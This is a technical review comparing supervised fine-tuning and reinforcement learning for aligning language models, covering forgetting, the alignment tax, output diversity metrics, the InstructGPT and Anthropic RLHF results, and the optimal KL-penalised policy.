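# Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Language Models: What Each Preserves and What Each Changes

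## The two training methods and what it means to preserve behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are the two main methods for changing how a language model behaves after its initial training. Developers use them to turn a program that continues arbitrary text into one that follows instructions, declines dangerous requests or solves mathematics problems. Both methods can also make a model worse at tasks the new training didn't cover, and can make it give nearly the same answer every time someone asks the same question. The methods seem to differ in how much they cause each of these side effects, and researchers disagree about the size and cause of the difference.

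A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses. Researchers write this distribution as π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x, and call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For example, a prompt asking for a name for a grey cat might yield "Smoky" a fifth of the time, "Ash" a tenth of the time, and many other names less often. Fine-tuning of any kind changes these probabilities.

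Developers train pretrained models further because web text is a poor guide to what users want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. The paper's model, InstructGPT, learned to follow instructions first from demonstrations and then from rewards, and most later pipelines derive from that design.

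### Demonstrations and rewards

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone supplies a demonstration: a prompt x together with a response y that the model ought to give. Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the demonstration. At each position the model is given the prompt and the demonstration's earlier tokens, and the loss depends on the probability it assigns to the next token in the demonstration. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so the least probable tokens influence training most. Because the probabilities at a position must sum to one, raising the demonstrated token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. The loss does not distinguish good alternatives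 from bad ones. If each prompt has a single demonstration, the loss is lowest when the model gives that response with probability one, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*.

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the model's own attempts. The model samples responses to a prompt, something scores them, and training adjusts their probabilities according to the scores. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the policy-gradient loss in a form that sits neatly beside the SFT loss:

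$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi}\;A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

A(x, y) is the advantage, the reward of a response relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the model attempts an arithmetic problem four times and gets it right once. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The update makes the correct attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would have no effect on the update.

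*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how the RL loss becomes the SFT loss when every response has an advantage of 1 and the responses come from a fixed dataset. The methods therefore differ in two ways. First, RL uses on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained, while SFT normally uses off-policy data, such as responses from human writers or another model. Second, RL can explicitly lower the probability of bad responses by giving them a negative advantage, while SFT only raises the probability of the responses it trains on.

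On-policy training can only reinforce responses the model already produces at least occasionally, whereas demonstrations can move it towards text it would almost never have written. The benefit of negative feedback is less obvious. Because on-policy data and negative feedback can be used separately, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two hybrids, each with only one of these features. In 1–0 REINFORCE, the model samples its own responses and trains only on the correct ones, with weight 1, which amounts to SFT on data it generated itself. SimPO trains on the contrast between good and bad responses, both taken from outside sources. Comparing these hybrids with the standard methods shows which feature accounts for the difference between SFT and RL.

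### Where the rewards come from

There is no formula for a good response to most of what people want from an assistant, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model. People compare two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, and a copy of the language model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to score the preferred response higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if one response scores 2 points higher, the probability that a person prefers it is 88%. During RL, the reward model's scores replace human judgments, so its mistakes become part of the objective.

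To limit the harm, RLHF usually adds a KL penalty. Training maximises

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr),$$

where r is the reward model's score and the reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before RL. If the trained policy has become twenty times as likely as the reference to give some response, the log ratio is about 3 nats. At β = 0.05, the setting that Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used, that costs 0.15 of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty: to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and to stop it collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

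The log ratio, averaged over the policy's own samples, is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. The divergence in the other direction, which averages over the reference model's samples, can be very different. If the reference model splits evenly between two responses and the trained policy always gives one of them, the divergence used in the penalty is only 0.69 nats. The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to half of the reference model's samples.

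PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the standard algorithm for RLHF. It collects a batch of responses, calculates advantages using a value function (a second learned output that predicts the expected reward), and takes several small update steps. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability too much at once. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) doesn't use a value function. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, as in the arithmetic example, then usually divides the result by the spread of the rewards.

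GRPO became popular together with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the response, such as by comparing a final number with the known answer or running code against tests. There is no learned reward model to exploit, but verifiable rewards require tasks with checkable answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, call RL with verifiable rewards "a dominant paradigm" for training after pretraining.

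Direct preference optimization (DPO) falls between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It aims to maximise the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF but trains directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. The pairs often come from the reference model, so they are nearly on-policy at the start and become steadily less so as the policy changes.

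The term "RL" covers different training methods. Kirk and colleagues used PPO with a learned reward model and a KL penalty, while Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO with a binary success signal and no explicit KL penalty. Results from one set-up may not apply to the other.

### Three senses of "preserve"

Papers on these methods talk about what training preserves, and they mean at least three things by it.

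Retention means keeping abilities on tasks other than the one being trained. For example, a model that learns to use software tools has retained its knowledge of history if it can still answer history questions. Losing such abilities is called forgetting, and when alignment training causes the loss, Ouyang and colleagues call it an "alignment tax".

Kirk and colleagues distinguish per-input diversity, the variety among responses to one prompt, from across-input diversity, the variety among responses to different prompts. A chatbot that used the same sixteen stock replies for every prompt would have high per-input diversity but very little across-input diversity. Sometimes variety alone is not enough. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) separates covering the valid outputs from matching a target distribution over them. For example, a simulated coin should land on both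 sides, and on heads half the time.

Steerability is how readily the prompt moves a model away from its default behaviour. Sorensen and colleagues test it by showing a model a task description and some examples, such as one person's answers to a survey, and measuring how well it predicts the next answer. Dierking and colleagues use everyday decisions in which two values conflict, and count a question as steerable only if the model follows instructions to favour either value.

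A recipe request, an example that Dierking and colleagues also use, shows how a chatbot can lose nearly all its per-input diversity on a prompt and keep its steerability. Someone asks for a dinner idea in ten fresh conversations and gets roast chicken ten times. When the user mentions being vegan, the chatbot switches at once to a decent lentil curry. Many users would not mind, since a narrow default can be what the developer intended, provided that the chatbot departs from it when a request calls for something else.

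Experiments support this distinction. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a value disagreement until they had trouble taking the other side even on request. Further training only on identifying which of two answers expresses a stated view restored much of the steerability and left the default mostly unchanged. Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and found significantly lower accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons on steerability tasks, and higher accuracy in 7. On ordinary capability tasks, accuracy fell in only 2 of 24 comparisons and rose in 8, so an evaluation limited to those tasks would have largely missed the loss of steerability.

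### Measuring forgetting

Researchers usually measure forgetting by benchmark drop, the fall in a model's scores on unrelated benchmarks after training. Shenfeld and colleagues used six such benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems). Benchmark drop is easy to run and to compare between papers, but it can miss many changes in the model's behaviour.

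Averaging over benchmarks can hide a loss on one behind a gain on another. In *CFA* (2026), a study of forgetting after RL, 20 of 68 training runs had an average change better than −5%, which most readers would take as no forgetting, but lost more than 20% on their worst benchmark. One GRPO run on a navigation task gained 0.4% on average while its score on a counting benchmark fell by 40.5%. An easy remedy is to report the worst benchmark result alongside the mean.

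Gains and losses can also cancel within a single benchmark. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) observe that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another, so they count questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. They also correct for luck, because if two models guessed at random on two-option questions, 25% of the questions would appear to be forgotten. For questions with k options, they estimate the share of lucky right answers before training as (1 − a)/(k − 1), where a is the accuracy before training. They multiply this by the error rate after training and subtract the result from the raw forgetting rate. The correction assumes that models guess uniformly when they don't know the answer, which real models may not do.

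Comparing a model only before and after training can also miss temporary losses. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks success on each prompt from checkpoint to checkpoint. A prompt whose success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and then returns to 0.8 adds nothing to the overall change, even though the model lost the skill and relearned it during training.

A lower test score can reflect a change in how a model answers rather than a loss of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised for code might answer a question about an American president and then add code, often with further answers embedded in it, so the grader had trouble finding the real one. The model still had the knowledge, but the test didn't detect it. A score can also rise because the model has better access to what it already knew.

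### Measuring variety

Kirk and colleagues measured per-input diversity by sampling 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, scoring each set for diversity, and averaging the scores. For across-input diversity, they took one response per prompt and scored those responses together. Both measurements depend on the diversity metric used.

The oldest family counts words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) by the total number. Longer texts inevitably repeat themselves, so the ratio falls with length, which is awkward here because RLHF tends to make responses longer. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the denominator with the number of distinct tokens one would expect from random draws. Their expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) is

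$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right)},$$

with N distinct tokens, C tokens in all and a vocabulary of size V. For a vocabulary of 30,000, a text of 1,000 tokens has an expected count of about 984, and one of 10,000 tokens about 8,500. The formula pretends that every token is equally likely, which is far from true of language, and Liu and colleagues found that the score still declined with length on some datasets, Twitter among them.

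Word counts are not sensitive to meaning, however they are corrected for length. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers for sets of replies to the same line. One line asked what someone had missed in the first twenty minutes. One set of five replies ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?", while the five replies in another set all meant "not much". Distinct-n could not tell such sets apart, although human judges could. Word counts are also unreliable on garbled text, which is full of unusual n-grams.

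Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. A network such as Sentence-BERT (SBERT) turns each response into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) reports the rank correlation between various scores and whether the crowdworkers had aimed for varied content. It was 0.34 for distinct-n, 0.59 for Sentence-BERT and 0.63 for human raters.

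That result comes from short dialogue and does not transfer to mathematics. Lee and colleagues collected pairs of correct solutions to the same problem and had people judge whether both used the same approach. Solutions share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions and the formatting of the answer, which obscures differences in approach. Rewording can also make solutions with the same approach look different. Light changes of notation were enough to push two such solutions further apart, by both word overlap and embedding distance, than two solutions with different approaches.

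Stasaski and Hearst's own measure uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to classify each ordered pair of responses. A contradiction scores +1, an entailment (one response implies the other) scores −1, and a neutral pair scores 0, so two contradictions, three neutral pairs and one entailment total 1. The measure matched Sentence-BERT at 0.59, and a version weighted by the classifier's confidence reached 0.62. It suits opinions and conversational replies, but two poems about unrelated things add nothing to the score because they don't contradict each other. Two conflicting answers to a factual question also count as diversity, even though at least one is wrong. NLI models are trained on short sentences, so Kirk and colleagues applied theirs to single sentences drawn from the responses.

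The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, answers the question "how many different things are in this sample?" It starts from a matrix K of similarities between all n responses, takes the eigenvalues λ of K/n, and computes

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr).$$

The Vendi score is 1 when all n responses are identical and n when they are all completely dissimilar. This scale is easier to interpret than an average distance because going from four equally common, unrelated kinds of response to eight doubles the score, but raises the average dissimilarity only from 0.75 to 0.875. Rare kinds add little to the score, so ninety responses of one kind and ten of another, unrelated kind score 1.38. The user has to choose the similarity function, however, and a Vendi score built on embeddings inherits their errors. The score also doesn't measure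 quality, and Friedman and Dieng advise reporting a quality measure next to it.

Work on mathematics and code mostly relies on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Given n sampled attempts at a problem, of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. Its connection with variety is indirect. A model that has settled on one line of attack for each problem will solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and further attempts do not help it. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) has a small invented example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, another with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On a single attempt the first model is far ahead, 53% to 13%. With twenty attempts it reaches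 only about 67%, and the more scattered model reaches 84%.

Pass@k can mislead when k is large. On multiple-choice questions, enough guesses will include the right option even if the model can't work out the answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that even with open answers, as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving, so a problem it rarely solves by luck counts as much as one it solves reliably.

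Pass@k also doesn't measure how correct solutions differ from one another. Lee and colleagues used a language model to group correct solutions by approach, after checking its judgments against their human labels. GRPO training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4%, while the expected number of distinct approaches among sixteen correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79.

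## What the InstructGPT study measured

InstructGPT is a natural place to begin, because Ouyang and colleagues tested supervised and RL-trained versions of the same model side by side, with human raters and with older benchmarks. They worked at OpenAI and started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

### The three training stages

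OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labellers, after testing how well they spotted and handled sensitive content. The labellers wrote demonstrations and ranked responses. Many of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version of InstructGPT through OpenAI's web interface, and the labellers wrote the rest. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Over 96% of the data was in English.

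The first stage was SFT for 16 epochs (passes through the data) on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first epoch, but human ratings and reward-model scores kept improving, so Ouyang and colleagues chose the final model by its reward-model score. The mismatch probably arose because the loss penalises a model for assigning high probability to one good answer when the labeller wrote a different one, while a rater sees only the answer the model gives. Overfitting of this kind could therefore reduce the variety of a model's answers without lowering its ratings.

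The second stage trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\;\log \sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\bigr).$$

Here r_θ(x, y) is the score that the reward model, with parameters θ, gives response y to prompt x. The labeller preferred y_w to y_l, D is the set of comparisons, and K is the number of responses the labeller ranked. The logistic function σ converts a difference in scores into the Bradley–Terry probability of a preference. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss, and if it scores 2 points lower, the pair adds 2.13. Dividing by the number of pairs stops prompts with long rankings from dominating. Each training step also keeps all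 the pairs from a prompt together. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs.

The study used one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, to train policies of all three sizes, because training a 175B reward model could be unstable. In a test of generalisation, reward models predicted the preferences of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models probably had little consistent preference left to learn.

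In the third stage, PPO trained the policy on 31,000 customer prompts. This stage needed no new human labels. The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi}}\Bigl[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Bigr] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\bigl[\log \pi(x)\bigr].$$

The first expectation is over customer prompts and the policy's responses to them, and it contains the reward and the KL penalty, with β = 0.02. The second is over passages x from GPT-3's pretraining data, and log π(x) is the log-probability that the policy gives to x. The coefficient γ sets the weight of this pretraining term. The method is ordinary PPO when γ = 0 and PPO-ptx when γ = 27.8, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to the PPO-ptx models. Each update adds the gradient from the rewards to γ times the gradient from pretraining text.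 Training used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated.

### What the labellers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose data wasn't in the training set. GPT-3 got the lowest ratings. It did better with a prefix that put it into an instruction-following mode (two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix). SFT did better still, and PPO did best. Adding pretraining text to PPO made little difference to the ratings.

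In 85 ± 3% of comparisons, labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, and in 71 ± 4% they preferred it to GPT-3 with the prefix. They also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, which had learned from only 13,000 demonstrations. The T0 model won 26.8% and InstructGPT won 73.4%. The FLAN, T0 and SFT models were all trained with supervised learning, so the content of the demonstrations mattered a great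 deal. Public datasets favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

InstructGPT also followed instructions in kinds of prompts that were rare in its fine-tuning data. It could answer questions about code and write a French story about a time-travelling frog, while GPT-3 responded to the story request with more writing prompts. The transfer was incomplete, since a request in Swedish for the same story produced one mostly in English.

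The gap between SFT and PPO may not be entirely due to reinforcement learning, because the two sets of models differed in several other ways. PPO learned from the comparison data, which influenced the SFT model only when the reward model helped to choose its final version. Customers wrote all of the PPO prompts and the test prompts, but only 11% of the SFT prompts. PPO also started from a different model than the SFT model in the ratings, one trained on the demonstrations for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Training the 175B PPO-ptx model took about twelve times as much computation as training the SFT model, although both took very little compared with pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues suggest simpler alternatives for future work, such as imitating a subset of the responses in the comparison data. A baseline like that would have shown how much of the improvement came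 from the extra human judgments and how much from PPO.

### The alignment tax

The gains in human ratings came with losses on public benchmarks, known as an alignment tax. The losses were especially noticeable on four benchmarks. SQuADv2 contains questions about a paragraph, including some that the paragraph doesn't answer. DROP contains questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible of several continuations of a short description. The fourth benchmark is translation from French to English.

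The scores for the 175B models are below. SQuADv2 and DROP use F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Translation uses BLEU, which compares short sequences of words with a reference translation, and HellaSwag uses the percentage of correct choices. In the zero-shot setting the model gets only an instruction and the question, while in the few-shot setting it also gets solved examples.

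| Benchmark | Setting | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
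| French to English | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Plain PPO scored below GPT-3 in every row. SFT alone scored below GPT-3 in seven of the eight rows, but mostly by smaller margins than PPO. Both methods did better on other benchmarks. On RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another, zero-shot accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.0% with SFT and to 70.4% with PPO.

Without examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored almost 12 points below GPT-3 on DROP. With four solved passages, it scored slightly above GPT-3. The model could hardly have relearned arithmetic from four examples, so it had probably kept the ability and changed how it answered. The PPO model, even with examples, scored 7.5 points below GPT-3 on DROP and almost 18 below on SQuADv2. Either PPO had weakened the underlying skills, or the model kept to its own style of answering even when the prompt showed another.

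A correct answer can lose many F1 points just for being wordy. Suppose the reference answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "It was people aged 25 to 44". Only three of the model's seven words match, so its F1 score, based on simple word overlap, is 60 out of 100. The labellers' demonstrations for their own prompts were short, with a median of 18 tokens, which may have helped the SFT model on these tests, while RLHF tends to lengthen responses. Ouyang and colleagues did not separate wordiness from lost ability, so PPO's real disadvantage on question answering may be smaller than the gap in the table. Wordiness is a less convincing explanation for translation, where PPO lost more than 13 points in both settings, because a good translation is about as long as its reference.

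The difference between the methods also depended on model size. The next table shows the average points lost relative to a GPT-3 of the same size, across the zero-shot and few-shot scores for SQuADv2, DROP and translation. The average mixes F1 with BLEU, so it is only a rough guide.

| Model size | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 7.5 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 6B | 5.3 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| 175B | 4.8 | 14.7 | 4.4 |

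SFT and plain PPO caused about the same amount of forgetting at 1.3B parameters, but PPO caused three times as much at 175B. This difference may partly reflect tuning, since the team was able to try only two learning rates for PPO at 175B and searched more widely at the smaller sizes. Still, the original study doesn't support the idea that reinforcement learning always causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, because PPO with a learned reward model and no pretraining text caused as much or more.

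### Why pretraining text worked better than a stronger penalty

PPO-ptx reversed most of the performance losses caused by plain PPO. It scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and matched it on few-shot SQuADv2. It still scored lower than GPT-3 on translation and on zero-shot DROP, where it scored about the same as SFT.

Raising β, the coefficient of the KL penalty that is meant to limit drift, did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3B model, without pretraining text and with GPT-3 as the reference model. They raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the usual setting, and the reward fell sharply. Using the model from the start of PPO as the reference gave similar results. With pretraining text and γ of at least 20, the scores recovered and the reward fell only a little.

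This is probably because the penalty and the pretraining term apply to different text. The penalty depends on the policy's own responses to customers' prompts. Customers rarely asked for French translation, so the policy could get much worse at it while the penalty stayed low. A larger β mostly limits the changes that the reward is meant to produce. The pretraining term covers a broad sample of the text GPT-3 learned from, so getting worse at predicting that text directly lowers the objective.

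The two terms also measure drift in opposite directions. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of RLHF, shows that maximising the log-probability of a body of text amounts to minimising a KL divergence averaged over that text. This direction heavily penalises a policy for giving almost no probability to something in the data, whereas the RLHF penalty lets it drop some kinds of text with little penalty. Ouyang and colleagues report no run with a KL penalty on pretraining passages. Such a run would have shown whether the choice of text or the direction of the divergence mattered more. They credit the text, calling the pretraining distribution "critical" for keeping the original model's capabilities.

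The KL penalty was still useful for its original purpose. Even with pretraining text mixed into the training, human ratings were poor when the penalty's coefficient, β, was 0 or 2, and best when it was around 0.01 to 0.02.

Mixing in pretraining data doubled the training time. With four pretraining examples per response instead of eight, the policy often became worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. When the team trained the 1.3B model for twice the usual time, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below, so the pretraining data had slowed the forgetting but not stopped it. Mixing in this data can also preserve unwanted behavior. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, most PPO models improved on GPT-3, but the 1.3B PPO-ptx model did slightly worse. Later work on supervised fine-tuning uses the same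 method under the name "replay".

### Anthropic's results on model size

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the alignment tax, the loss of benchmark accuracy from alignment training, depended on model size. They trained seven models at Anthropic, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with PPO and a learned reward model. Small models lost accuracy on a wide range of benchmarks. The 13B and 52B models improved on every zero-shot benchmark except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and held steady on average in the few-shot setting. Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses" and put the threshold between losses and gains at roughly 10 billion parameters.

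Anthropic's recipe differed from OpenAI's. Instead of a supervised stage with human demonstrations, Anthropic first trained each model to imitate the predictions of a 52B model whose prompt contained sample conversations with a helpful assistant. It added no pretraining text during RL, and its KL coefficient was 0.001, so small that the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), had found the same dependence on size without any alignment training. Placing the sample conversations before a Python programming problem made small models noticeably worse at solving it, but made 13B and 52B models better. A prompt does not change a model's parameters, so the small models had not lost their ability to program, but the extra text seems to have interfered with it. Some of the performance that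 small models lose after RLHF could have a similar cause. Another possible cause, which Bai and colleagues mention, is that their feedback came from conversations with 52B models and may have suited smaller models less well.

In OpenAI's results, by contrast, plain PPO lowered benchmark scores most at 175B. Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of benchmarks. Five of the seven that Bai and colleagues averaged are multiple-choice tests, where the wording of an answer doesn't affect the score, and TriviaQA, the one exception to their large models' gains, asks for free answers. OpenAI's largest losses were on tasks where the model writes its own answer. Benchmark choice can't explain all of the disagreement, because both studies used HellaSwag, where plain PPO lowered the 175B GPT-3's score by between 3 and 4 points while Anthropic's large models improved. Neither paper isolates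 the effects of the remaining differences between the training recipes.

Bai and colleagues found another change that benchmarks missed. They applied RLHF to models that had trained on Python code, then measured how well the models predicted answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. The RLHF models were better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones but worse at predicting the text of both, even though the large ones had improved on the HumanEval programming problems.

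### Hints about variety

Ouyang and colleagues used two tests for social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which present pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a pronoun. The score is the entropy of the model's choice between the two sentences. One bit means that the model assigns them equal probability, and zero means that it assigns all the probability to one. These tests are the closest the study came to measuring how varied the model's responses were, because it did not sample repeated responses to a prompt and measure how much they differed.

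With no special instruction, the 175B GPT-3 averaged 0.735 bits of entropy on Winogender, compared with 0.503 for the SFT model, 0.618 for PPO and 0.737 for PPO-ptx. For a single pair, 0.735 bits corresponds to a probability split of about 79 to 21, and 0.503 bits to about 89 to 11. The models ranked in the same order on CrowS-Pairs, with 0.410 for GPT-3, 0.241 for SFT, 0.326 for PPO and 0.413 for PPO-ptx. Ouyang and colleagues write that the instructed models seem more certain of their outputs whether or not those outputs are stereotypes.

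The SFT model became the most certain of the four models, and pretraining text kept PPO-ptx close to GPT-3. The SFT model's certainty could easily have come from training for sixteen epochs on a small dataset, whereas the PPO models trained on the demonstrations for only two. The result is weak evidence about variety because it concerns the relative probability of two given sentences, and a model could be sure about a pronoun and still write many different stories. The result also depends on the prompt. When the instruction asked for respectful and unbiased text, the entropy of PPO-ptx on CrowS-Pairs fell from 0.413 to 0.243.

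Bai and colleagues state more directly that RL usually leaves a language model with a much narrower distribution. Their RLHF models were more than ten times less likely than ordinary language models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. On a reworded version of the test, the RLHF models behaved much like the pre-RL models did at a sampling temperature of about 0.6, which makes likely words even likelier. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this loss of across-input diversity to their data. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what a good reply would look like. Training on a larger share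 of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

A narrower distribution did not hurt performance over repeated attempts at programming. On HumanEval, the 52B model scored higher after RLHF at every k that Bai and colleagues tried, from pass@1 to pass@100. However, they chose the best sampling settings separately for each model and each k, and a higher temperature can restore some of the lost variety. Prompting the original model with examples of helpful behaviour worked slightly better than RLHF.

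Bai and colleagues also asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or concentrates it on some of the things it could already do. They noticed that for much of training the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, as one would expect while the policy is still close to its starting point. Nobody had optimised the starting policy for this reward, so a small change δ in the policy alters the reward in proportion to δ. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the starting policy, so it grows in proportion to δ², and the reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence.

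Earlier work showed a similar curve for rejection sampling, which draws several responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Choosing the best of 64 responses corresponds to a divergence of about 4.2 nats, and by a very rough comparison the final RLHF models did about as well or better. Rejection sampling can only select from what the model already produces. If much of RLHF works the same way, it improves the average response partly by reducing variety.

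## What the mathematics says about variety

A short calculation gives the exact policy that RL with a KL penalty would reach given unlimited training and a fully flexible model. The corresponding target for supervised fine-tuning is the distribution of the demonstrations. Neither method necessarily reaches its target, but comparing the targets shows which losses of variety follow from the objectives and which must have another cause.

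### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, x can drop out of the notation, and training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Now define a candidate distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

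$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*. The result is older than language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for an agent's whole sequence of steps and traces it to earlier work on control theory.

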